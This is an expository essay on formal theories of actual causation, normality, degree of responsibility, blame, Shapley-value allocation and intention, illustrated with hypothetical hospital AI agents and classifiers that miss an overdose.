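The modeller can sometimes avoid counting the strangers as causes by leaving them out of the model, since only modelled variables can be causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example where this doesn't work. A hospital has 100 doctors, and the one responsible for a patient called Billy forgets to treat him, though any of the other 99 could have done so. If the inquiry also concerns the other doctors' own patients, the model needs variables for those doctors, and then all 99 become causes of Billy's illness because they didn't treat him.

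### Two cases with the same equations

The hospital cases have a related problem. Both fit the equation H = R AND A, with different meanings for the letters.

| Variable | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | the pharmacy has the drug | a doctor orders the overdose |
| A = 1 | the agent orders the overdose | the agent stays silent |
| H = 1 | the patient suffers the injury | the patient suffers the injury |

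In both cases the context sets R and A to 1. So under any definition that depends only on the equations and the context, A = 1 is a cause of the injury in both cases or in neither. Writing silence as 0 instead of 1 wouldn't change this, because the definitions don't depend on how the values are labelled.

Philosophers call such pairs structural isomorphs. Ned Hall and Christopher Hitchcock raised the problem in separate papers in 2007, and the argument runs as follows:

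1. Two situations can share the same equations and the same context.
2. A definition that depends only on the equations and the context gives both situations the same verdict.
3. For some of these pairs, the correct verdicts differ.
4. So no such definition is correct in every case.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute step 3, which the hospital cases don't prove. Many people would say that the agent's silence caused the injury too, especially if its job was to raise alerts. Hitchcock gave a better pair of cases, based on an example by Eric Hiddleston. An assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in it, and the man survives. If A means that the assassin adds no poison, B that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S that the man survives, then S = A OR B. The forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started has the same equation.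 The modified definition counts the match as part of the cause of that fire, so it must also count the antidote as part of the cause of the man's survival, although there was no poison to counteract.

Hall's example was police who guard a house on a night when no burglar comes. By the same reasoning, a monitoring agent would share credit for every healthy patient on a ward where nobody had ordered an overdose.

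### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern addressed this problem in 2008 by adding a normality ordering to the model, which ranks possible situations by how typical or proper they are. He took the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed in 1986 that people imagining how an event could have gone differently tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. Suppose a man usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6, but unusually bad traffic delays him until 6:10. People call the traffic the cause of his lateness, although he would also have been on time if he had left at 5:20.

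Here, a situation is a choice of value for every variable in the model, and s ⪰ t means that situation s is at least as normal as situation t. Every situation is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ v, then s ⪰ v. Halpern's original version gave each situation a number, so any two could be compared. Halpern and Hitchcock later allowed a modeller to leave two situations unranked relative to each other.

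The repair adds one clause to AC2. The imagined situation in which the outcome doesn't happen must be at least as normal as what actually happened:

s(X = x′, W = w) ⪰ s(actual)

Halpern considered requiring the imagined situation to be strictly more normal, but this would rule out too much. If a candidate won an election by 6 votes to 5 and all voting patterns were equally normal, no single vote would count as a cause of the victory. Halpern and Hitchcock attached their clause to the 2005 definition, but it can be added to other definitions that work in the same way, including the modified one.

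With the clause in place, the gardener's failure still counts as a cause, because a situation in which he waters the flowers, as he is paid to, is more normal than one in which he doesn't. The strangers' failures no longer count as causes, because a situation in which a stranger waters the flowers is less normal than what happened. The equations are unchanged, and it is still true that the flowers would have lived if a stranger had watered them.

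For the 100 doctors, Halpern used these ranks, where a lower number is more normal:

| Rank | Situation |
|---|---|
| 0 | no doctor is responsible for Billy, and none treats him |
| 1 | one doctor is responsible for Billy and treats him |
| 2 | one doctor is responsible for Billy, and nobody treats him |
| 3 | one doctor is responsible for Billy, but another treats him |

What happened has rank 2. The situation in which Billy's own doctor treats him has rank 1, so that doctor's failure to treat him is a cause. The situation in which any other doctor treats him has rank 3, which is less normal than what happened, so it is excluded. Treating Billy is normal for whoever is responsible for him and odd for everyone else, so giving each variable one fixed "normal" value isn't enough.

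Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to grade causes. They compare the most normal imagined situation that shows each candidate to be a cause, and the candidate with the most normal one is the best cause. If somebody thinks it at least as normal for passers-by to water the flowers as not to, their failures to water them become causes again but still rank below the gardener's. The same comparison explains why people say that a match, rather than the oxygen, caused a fire. In a laboratory chamber that is normally free of oxygen, they might well name the oxygen.

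Philosophers who agree on all the facts about the flowers still disagree about omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock represent their views as different orderings:

- Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes. This amounts to treating inaction as always more normal than action, so only the hot weather caused the flowers to die.
- Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary status. Watering is at least as normal as not watering, but cool weather is more normal still, so the heat is the better cause.
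- David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count omissions as full causes. Watering and cool weather are then about equally normal, and the strangers are causes along with the gardener.
- Sarah McGrath makes the verdict depend on whether the person was supposed to water the flowers.

It is not always clear what counts as an omission, which is a difficulty for the first view. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or merely not breathed. The same question arises with software. If the pharmacy's system waits for the agent to return "approved" before it fills an order, the agent's failure to object is also a logged action.

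On McGrath's view, the verdict in case two depends on the agent's assignment. If the hospital has told the agent to check doses, an alert is more normal than silence, and the silence is a cause of the injury. If the agent reads the orders only to count stock, an alert would be unusual, and its silence isn't a cause. In case one, the agent's order is a cause under either assignment, because neither job includes ordering ten times the intended dose. The two cases can therefore get different verdicts, but the difference depends on the agent's duties and does not by itself separate causing harm from allowing it.

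The antidote case shows why it can be useful to leave situations unranked. For the antidote to count as a cause, the imagined situation has to be at least as normal as the actual one. Each contains one unusual event, the poison in the imagined situation and the antidote in the actual one. Halpern's 2008 ranks give both situations rank 1, so the antidote should still have met the requirement, although he wrote that it did not. Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two situations as incomparable, which excludes the antidote. It also means that the assassin's restraint isn't a cause of the man's survival, a result they find acceptable.

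Grading causes is less reliable for long chains of events. In the 1877 Irish case *Regina v. Faulkner*, a lit match ignited rum on a ship, the ship burned, its insurer lost a great deal of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The court held that lighting the match was not a legal cause of his death. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by ranking the insurer's loss as a better cause than the match, since the match led to the death only because of several unusual conditions, such as the rum. But their calculation uses the 2005 definition, which lets them suppose there was no rum and no insurance. The modified definition doesn't allow this, so the only way to test the insurer's loss is to imagine that an insured ship burns and the insurer loses nothing. That is stranger than nobody lighting a match, so the match becomes the better cause.

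### An experiment on norms and causal judgement

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested whether breaking a rule affects people's judgements about causes. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Each participant rated one of two claims, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

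The problem arose only because both took pens, so the equation is again an AND with both variables at 1, and each action is a but-for cause. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since both groups typically took pens, so the remaining explanation is the rule.

In 2010, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment using a scale from 1 to 7, and added a version in which professors were also allowed to take pens. The table converts the 2008 figures to this scale, on which 4 is neutral.

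| Experiment | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, professor breaks the rule | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professor breaks the rule | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, both are allowed | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The effect remained when the study was repeated, but the gap fell from 3.4 points to about 1.5, and participants were on average neutral about whether the professor had caused the problem. The assistant's rating rose by a point when the professor was allowed to take pens, although the assistant behaved the same way. This supports the idea that people compare causes with one another.

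These experiments measure what people say about causes, which may be mistaken. Mark Alicke found that people are more likely to say somebody caused a bad outcome if they have a negative opinion of that person, a bias that an investigator would want to avoid.

### Whether moral judgement belongs in causation

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their account makes actual causation partly subjective, value-laden and dependent on context. Many people think causation should be an objective fact, which a rule about who may take pens is not. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objective part is in the equations, which experiments can test. Judgements of actual causation are made afterwards for a special purpose, often to decide who or what was responsible. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that these judgements help people find the right thing to correct. If the flowers die, it makes more sense to speak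 to the gardener than to the whole town.

John Stuart Mill and David Lewis took the opposite view, that everything the outcome depended on is equally a cause and that picking one out reflects the speaker's interests. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that there is an objective structure and that people select from it for practical reasons. They differ from Mill and Lewis only in wanting to use the phrase "actual causation" for the result of that selection.

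The more serious worry for an investigator, which Halpern himself raised, is that a modeller can make any causal claim false by choosing an ordering in which what happened is more normal than every alternative that would have avoided the outcome. Halpern thought that psychology and law limit this choice, and that a lawyer would have to argue for an ordering as for anything else. An investigator could also count the same fault twice. If the agent's silence is a cause because the agent neglected its duty, then the finding that the agent caused the injury is not additional evidence against it. The investigator can avoid this double counting by reporting separately what follows from the equations and what follows from the ordering.

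### The alternative of rejecting the model

Other philosophers want to solve the problem without norms. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald says that structural isomorphs pose a dilemma. Either we are wrong to think that the two situations differ causally, or the model they share is unsuitable ("inapt") for at least one of them, even though all its equations are true. She argues that the model is inapt, and builds on a 2017 proposal by Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer that a model must include the situation's "essential structure".

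What the model of the antidote case leaves out is the chemical reaction. Let N be 1 if the antidote neutralises poison in the coffee. With A = 1 still meaning that there is no poison, the equations become:

- N = B AND NOT A
- S = A OR N

There was no poison, so N is 0. The assassin's restraint is now a cause by itself, because the man dies if we suppose there was poison and hold N at 0. The antidote is not a cause, since removing it changes nothing while A is 1. It is not part of a cause either, because AC3 excludes any combination that adds something to the assassin's restraint. Halpern and Hitchcock also mention this solution and call it arguably preferable to their own.

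Blanchard and Schaffer did not say which structure is essential, so McDonald proposes a rule that requires modellers to include any variable that partially mediates between a cause and its effect. N is such a variable, because A remains in the equation for survival alongside it. Modellers may omit a variable that removes the cause from the equation for the effect. For example, if Suzy is the only person throwing a rock at a window, adding a variable for the rock hitting the window removes her throw from the equation for the window breaking, because the hit now determines whether the window breaks.

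She doesn't offer the rule as a solution for omissions, and it can't be one under the modified definition, which accepts every but-for cause. The agent's silence in case two remains a but-for cause however many accurate variables the modeller adds, and so does each stranger's failure to water the flowers. Adding variables could rule out the antidote as a cause only because it was never a but-for cause.

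Blanchard and Schaffer use a separate principle for omissions. A modeller could leave out variables for strangers, but would then need a reason to keep the gardener's. The obvious reason is that he was supposed to water the flowers, which is a norm. Halpern made a similar point about oxygen, which modellers leave in the background because its presence is so much more normal than its absence.

Two suitable models can also lead to different conclusions about whether the same event was a cause. McDonald notes in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that a theory of causation may count an event as a cause if it meets the theory's conditions in at least one suitable model, or may require it to meet them in all suitable models. The first rule helps a hospital that wants to show that the agent caused the injury, and the second helps a vendor that wants to deny it. The hospital and the vendor should agree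 on a rule before either proposes a model.

### What could count as normal for an AI system

Halpern and Hitchcock allow many kinds of norm, including statistical frequency, law, institutional policy, and the way a heart or an engine is supposed to work. For an AI system, "normal" could mean what it usually does, what its designers specified, or what someone assigned it to do. These standards can conflict. Suppose that in case two the logs show that the agent has caught only 3 in 10 overdoses, and that the vendor's specification covers only tablets, whereas the doctor ordered an injection. But the hospital's policy makes the agent responsible for checking every order.

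| Standard | What is normal here | Is the silence a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | silence | no |
| Specification | silence | no |
| Assigned duty | an alert | yes |

Frequency is a poor standard by itself because a bad record would protect the agent. Jonathan Livengood raised this problem with the example of a neighbour who has agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. He asked whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock guessed that the neighbour would be no less culpable, but that people would assign some of the causation to the homeowner for choosing him. In the hospital, that would mean considering whether whoever kept using an agent that missed most overdoses was also a cause. It is also unclear whose frequency matters, since silence may be typical for this agent but unusual among similar systems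 or human pharmacists.

A specification is easier to check, and Hitchcock and Knobe found that norms of proper functioning affect people's causal judgements just as other norms do. In Halpern's example, a seat belt that falls short of the legal standard may be a cause of a death in a crash, but if a belt meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, the law attributes the death to the circumstances. However, the specification itself may be wrong. If a faulty specification had required the agent in case one to order that dose, obeying it would be normal and the order would no longer be a cause of the injury. To find the fault, the investigator would need to include a variable for the specification.

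An assigned duty fits the gardener case best, and a contract or written policy can serve as evidence of it. But the duty must be one that an investigator can check without already knowing what caused the injury. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" fails this condition. An example of a rule that meets it is "raise an alert for any order above the maximum dose".

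If the standards conflict and the investigator doesn't decide which takes priority, the situations with and without an alert are incomparable. The silence then fails the extra clause in AC2 and isn't a cause, so leaving the question open has the same effect as deciding it in the vendor's favour.

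## Grading responsibility when there are several causes

The causation test gives only a yes or a no, so it can't distinguish degrees of responsibility when several people or systems contribute to an outcome. Suppose eleven people vote for either Mr B or Mr G. If Mr B wins 6–5, any one of his supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way, but if he wins 11–0, none of them could have done so alone. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each supporter is a cause of his victory in both elections, but a supporter seems more responsible for the narrow win.

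Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this difference into a number. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the outcome depend on that event. In the 6–5 election the result already depends on each majority vote, so k is 0 and each of the six majority voters has degree 1. The five who voted for Mr G have degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other supporters have to switch before one more vote would decide the result, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 election the figure would be 1/501.

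The formula assumes that the investigator knows the model and the context. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern defined the degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting.

### The formula under the modified definition

Under the modified definition, a single vote in the 11–0 election isn't a cause, because switching it only makes the result 10–1. Six votes have to switch before Mr B loses, so every set of six votes is a cause and each vote is part of many causes. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version of the formula that allows for this. An event that is part of no cause has degree 0. Otherwise its degree is

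1/(|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of variables in a cause that includes the event, and |W| is the number of variables held fixed to show that it is a cause. If there are several ways to show this, the investigator uses the one with the smallest total. In the 11–0 election the total is 6 + 0, which gives 1/6 again. In the 6–5 election it is 1 + 0, which gives 1. Both figures survive the change of definition.

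But the two formulas can give different degrees of responsibility in cases of preemption. Suzy's throw passes the causation test when the investigator freezes the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit. The 2004 formula gives her degree 1 because freezing that fact doesn't change it. The newer formula counts the frozen variable, so her degree is 1/2. The same happens in the hospital when the agent's order reaches the pharmacy just before the doctor's identical one. Both formulas give the doctor 0, but the agent gets 1 from the older formula and 1/2 from the newer one.

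Chockler and Halpern had another way to get a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we refuse to consider a situation in which Billy throws accurately and misses, we have to imagine that he didn't throw, which is one change.

### Three classifiers that miss an overdose

Suppose the hospital replaces the agent in case two with three AI classifiers. Each reads every order and either flags it or lets it pass. A doctor orders the overdose, all three classifiers let it pass, and no alarm sounds. Each classifier's degree of responsibility for the missing alarm depends on how many flags the system needs:

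- If one flag is enough, any classifier could have set off the alarm alone, so each has degree 1.
- If the system needs two flags, one other classifier has to flag the order before the third can make a difference, so each has degree 1/2.
- If it needs all three, two others have to flag the order first, so each has degree 1/3.

Both formulas give these numbers, because the investigator doesn't need to freeze anything. Now suppose that the system needs two flags and classifier 1 does flag the overdose. Classifiers 2 and 3 could each have supplied the second flag, so their degrees rise from 1/2 to 1, although they behaved exactly as before. This increase makes sense for a measure of how close a classifier came to preventing the outcome, but less sense for a measure of how badly it performed.

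The order of the rules reverses when the classifiers succeed. If all three flag an overdose and one flag is enough, each has degree 1/3 for the alarm. If the system needs all three flags, each has degree 1. Chockler and Halpern suggested using the degree this way to measure fault tolerance. If a component has degree 1 for a system's correct operation, its failure would stop the system, while degree 1/3 means that the system can survive the failure of any two components. The one-flag rule is therefore the most tolerant of missed overdoses, but it also gives each classifier the highest degree of responsibility if all three miss an overdose.

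### How hard the degree is to compute

For larger models, an algorithm can check whether the degree of responsibility is at least 1/k for some k, and use the result to halve the range of possible values. A thousand possible values take about ten checks, so the hard part is doing each check.

Alechina and colleagues proved that, under the modified definition, deciding whether an event is part of a cause is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class thought to be harder than NP. Confirming a proposed cause that includes the event means ruling out every smaller combination, whichever variables are held fixed.

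How hard the question is also depends on the version of the definition. Under the 2001 definition, if every variable is true or false, the question is only as hard as an NP problem. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, showed that this advantage disappears under the 2005 definition.

Some realistic systems are easier to analyse. Alechina and colleagues proved that under the modified definition the question becomes NP-complete if all variables are true or false and no equation contains a "not". If the equations contain only "and", a computer can find the degree in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size). The two-flag rule is in the NP-complete group because it is equivalent to "1 and 2 flag, or 1 and 3 flag, or 2 and 3 flag". The three-flag rule needs only "and",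 so a computer can find its degrees in polynomial time.

### Experiments on how people assign responsibility

In 2010, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado compared Chockler and Halpern's 2004 formula with people's judgements. Participants played a game with three computer players in which everyone counted triangles in complicated diagrams. Three groups of participants each had a different rule for combining the players' answers into a team result. After each round, participants assigned responsibility for the result to every player. Their judgements changed with the rule, and the formula predicted them better than the other models in the study.

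Aleksandrowicz and colleagues, who include Chockler and Halpern, describe the agreement as qualitative. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people consider how far somebody was from making a difference, but it does not support the exact fractions.

In 2012, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that people also consider how many ways a player could have made a difference. They used teams in which some players could contribute only if a partner also succeeded, while others could stand in for each other. When the team lost, participants put more blame on a player who had failed if the successful teammate needed that player than if the teammate was a substitute. Halpern thought a small change to the formula could capture this, but wanted further experiments before anyone treated it as the right definition for legal use.

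### Objections to the degree

One objection is that the degrees don't add up to one. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. This matters when they are used to divide a bill. Suppose two stones hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. If either stone alone would have broken it, each thrower has degree 1/2 and could be charged $50. If the bottle breaks only when both stones hit it, each thrower has degree 1, and the same method would charge them $200 in total.

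Redundancy can also reduce everyone's responsibility. Suppose the hospital uses an odd number n of classifiers and the alarm sounds only if a majority of them detect an overdose. If they all miss one, each has a degree of responsibility of 2/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for three classifiers, 1/6 for eleven and 1/51 for 101. A vendor could lower each classifier's degree by adding poor copies. Chockler and Halpern acknowledged that this conflicts with American tort law, where a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under the doctrine of joint and several liability, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from one thrower if the other has no money.

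The degree of responsibility also depends on how the modeller divides the variables. In Halpern's example, one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support Mr B. If neither may split their votes, the larger voter has degree 1 and the smaller has 0. If both may split them, the smaller voter's degree rises to 1/2 under the 2005 definition, because the larger voter could have split 4–4, and the other three votes would then have decided the result. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000. Under the modified definition, the smaller voter has degree 0 with or without splitting, because the larger voter can change the result alone.

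Dividing a single component into parts causes a similar problem. If an agent controls m of the variables in a cause, Alechina and colleagues give it a degree of m/k, where k is again |X| + |W|, and take the largest value available. Suppose the three classifiers come from different vendors and the alarm needs all three flags. When they all miss the overdose, each vendor has degree 1/3. If the modeller represents one classifier as two modules that both missed the overdose and both had to flag it, that vendor's degree rises to 2/4 and the other two fall to 1/4, even though the product and the incident are the same.

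Chockler and Halpern considered giving variables different weights, so that larger contributions count for more. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch collapses because it can bear only 999 pounds. They gave each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and proposed weights to raise the first person's degree. But the porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing, so both the original formula and the weighted one give each person degree 1. Weights would distinguish the two people if either load could break the porch by itself. The first person's degree would then be 0.9 and the second's 0.1.

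*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) raises a different objection, that the degree depends on the size of the smallest set of changes needed but not on how many sets of that size there are. Suppose the alarm needs a flag from classifier 3 and a flag from classifier 1 or 2. If all three miss the overdose, each has degree 1/2, because each needs one other classifier's flag for its own to make a difference. Classifier 3 could use a flag from either of the others, but classifiers 1 and 2 each need one from classifier 3.

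### Dividing responsibility with the Shapley value

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, proposed a measure that takes all of these combinations into account. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of dividing what a group of people achieves by cooperating. For the classifiers it works as follows:

1. Find every group of classifiers that could have set off the alarm by flagging the order, given how the others behaved.
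2. List every order in which the classifiers could join a group one at a time.
3. In each order, pick the classifier whose arrival first gives the group the power to set off the alarm.
4. Each classifier's share of responsibility is the fraction of orders in which step 3 picks it.

When the alarm needs classifier 3 and one other, classifier 3 completes the group in four of the six possible orders (1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 2-3-1). Classifier 1 completes it in 3-1-2, and classifier 2 in 3-2-1. Classifier 3's share is therefore 2/3, and the other two have 1/6 each.

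The table compares the two measures when all three classifiers miss the overdose. In the last row, classifier 3 receives classifier 1's output and would have flagged the overdose if classifier 1 had.

| What sets off the alarm | Degrees of classifiers 1, 2, 3 | Shapley shares of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| any one flag | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| any two flags | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| all three flags | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
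| classifier 3 and one other | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| any two flags, with 3 copying 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The Shapley shares add up to 1 in every row except those where no change by the participants would have prevented the outcome, in which case everybody's share is 0. The shares also distinguish between two elections that had troubled Chockler and Halpern. A voter who decides a 1–0 election and a majority voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the second voter might protest that 99 other people voted the same way. The Shapley value gives the first voter 1 and the second 1/100. Chockler and Halpern conceded that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, and wrote that Halpern was working on a definition based on the Shapley value.

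However, the first three rows of the table have the same Shapley shares, although one classifier alone could have prevented the failure in the first row and preventing it in the third required all three. Baier and colleagues intend their shares only for comparing participants within one case, whereas the degree of responsibility allows comparisons between cases. The Shapley value doesn't prevent dilution either. If one flag is enough and 101 classifiers all miss the overdose, each has a share of 1/101, although its degree of responsibility is still 1.

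The two measures also differ on preemption. Baier and colleagues apply the but-for test to groups and consider only changes to what the participants do, so they give Suzy and Billy a responsibility of 1/2 each, even though only Suzy's stone hit the bottle. They object to holding fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit, because nobody decided that. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot a person at the same time without knowing about each other. They argue that we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

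The assassins example is a good reason to condemn both people, but we can condemn Billy without saying that he broke the bottle. In the hospital example, the same method would assign half the responsibility for the injury to the doctor whose order the pharmacy cancelled. An investigator can avoid this by changing step 1 to look for groups that contain a cause under the modified definition, which would give the agent all the responsibility. Meir Friedenberg and Halpern had already combined the Shapley value with structural causal models in 2019 to distribute blame. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual agents in systems that behave probabilistically, which may suit AI agents whose outputs vary from run to run.

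The degree of responsibility is better for comparing alarm rules or finding a component whose failure would disable the system. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a fixed amount, such as the cost of repairs after one incident. Neither depends on whether a classifier's miss was excusable. Classifier 3 might receive the 2/3 share even if it was built to check only tablets and the overdose was an injection.

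## Blame, intention and what the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern used a firing squad to show how the degree of blame differs from the degree of responsibility. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he dies. One rifle held a live bullet and the other nine held blanks, but no marksman knew which rifle had the bullet. Only the man with the live bullet caused the death, so his degree of responsibility is 1 and everybody else's is 0, even though all ten made the same choice with the same information.

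They represent the agent's beliefs before acting as a list of situations it considers possible, with a probability for each. A situation consists of a causal model M and a context u. The agent can therefore be unsure about the facts (does this patient have high blood pressure?) and about how the world works (does this drug harm such patients?). The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over all these situations:

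blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × (degree of responsibility in M, u)

Each marksman considers ten situations possible, one for each rifle that might hold the bullet. If he thinks them equally likely, his blame is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. If he assigns probability p to having the bullet, his blame is p. A marksman wrongly certain that he has a blank has responsibility 1 and blame 0, while one wrongly certain that he has the bullet has responsibility 0 and blame 1.

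### Which beliefs to use

Suppose an officer had posted a list showing which rifle held the live bullet, and the marksmen had a duty to read it but didn't. Each marksman still has blame 1/10 based on what he actually believed. The man with the live bullet has blame 1, and the other nine have 0, if blame is based on what they should have believed.

The doctor who didn't know that his drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure also has blame 0 if we judge him by his actual beliefs. His blame is high if we judge him by the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure.

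A third possibility is to assess blame using beliefs from after the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before anybody knows the result, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once Glenn has a cold, he is either one of the 20% who would have caught it anyway or one of the 10% who caught it because of the spray. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, so the damage is $100.

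That 1/3, like the probability that asbestos made the difference to Ted's cancer, is an estimate of causation. It doesn't measure how bad Joe's decision was. To judge an agent's decision, an investigator should use the beliefs the agent had, or should have had, before making it.

### Blameworthiness and the cost of doing better

The degree of blame ignores what it would have cost the agent to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed a measure that includes this cost. They start with an action a, a bad outcome φ and an alternative action a′, and calculate how much less likely the agent thought φ would be under the alternative:

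δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost more. With c for the expected cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Whoever applies the formula chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the cost matters. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative action.

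In case two, suppose the agent put the chance of injury at 0.30 if it stayed silent, which costs nothing. It could also have alerted the nurse, at a cost of 1 for the interruption, or blocked the order, at a cost of 5 because a block might delay a drug the patient needs. With these invented figures, the formula gives:

| Alternative to silence | Chance of injury | δ | Extra cost | Result if N = 10 | Result if N = 100 |
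|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the nurse | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.198 |
| Block the order | 0.02 | 0.28 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.266 |

The agent's blameworthiness is 0.18 if N is 10, because it didn't raise the alert, and 0.266 if N is 100, because it didn't block the order. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expected N to vary with the situation but gave no rule for choosing it.

The costs are a bigger problem for AI systems, because they come from the agent's own utility function, which represents its preferences. If training had taught the agent to avoid alerts almost regardless of the consequences, an alert would count as very costly, and the agent would hardly be to blame for staying silent. An investigator can avoid this by using costs that a reasonable person would accept.

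Blameworthiness concerns a particular outcome. In one example, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If someone pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. If pulling the lever has no downside, someone who leaves it alone has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

The word "blameworthy" can mislead here. In the trolley problem, a person can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. By this measure, a person who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death, though most people think pulling it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledged that others might say "responsible" instead.

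### Groups that could have coordinated

A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. His choice would have mattered only if exactly nine of the others had overfished. He thought that unlikely, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. His beliefs are hard to call unreasonable, because they proved correct. But the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

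Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore compare what happened with what the group could have arranged. The fishermen might have installed sensors to monitor catches or lobbied for a legal limit. Each plan would have led to a different probability distribution over situations, at a cost that includes coordination. The formula is otherwise the same. If the best plan would have cut the chance of collapse from 0.95 to 0.15 at an extra cost of 20, and N is 100, the group's blameworthiness is (0.95 − 0.15) × (1 − 20/100) = 0.64. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination might cost almost N, and the group's blameworthiness falls towards 0. It does not depend on whether the fishermen would have wanted to coordinate.

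Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the total with the Shapley value. If the hundred fishermen are alike, each has 0.0064.

A group has no beliefs of its own, so assessing its blame requires choosing whose beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either one member's beliefs or society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe, and they allow the same choice for the costs.

### Tests for intention

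Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately from blameworthiness. In their account, an agent intended an action if it had a choice and expected the action to be at least as good, by its own preferences, as every alternative. An agent intended to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act once that outcome was settled. The test works like this:

1. Fix the outcome at the value that the action would give it.
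2. With the outcome fixed, compare the action with a chosen set of alternatives, called the reference set.
3. If some alternative is now at least as good as the action, the agent intended to affect the outcome.

Suppose Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and nothing if Sibella does. He intended to kill Rufus, because he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. He didn't intend to kill Sibella, because he would still plant it if she were going to die anyway.

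If Louis gains 50 units from each death, fixing either death alone still leaves him 50 units to gain from the other, so under the simple test he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow several outcomes to be fixed together, provided that no smaller set would also remove the reason to act. Fixing both deaths leaves Louis no reason to use the bomb, so he intended both.

Under one definition, an agent who intends to affect an outcome intends a particular result only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death, because the surgeon considered a better result, survival, possible.

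The choice of reference set can change which outcomes an agent is judged to have intended. Suppose a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, the shoes at 10.5 and avoiding the effort of a rescue at 1, so he saves George (a net value of 9) instead of the other two (8.5). If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intended to save George but not to spare his shoes. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intended both. An investigator who leaves the morally best action out of the reference set could therefore miss a discreditable motive.

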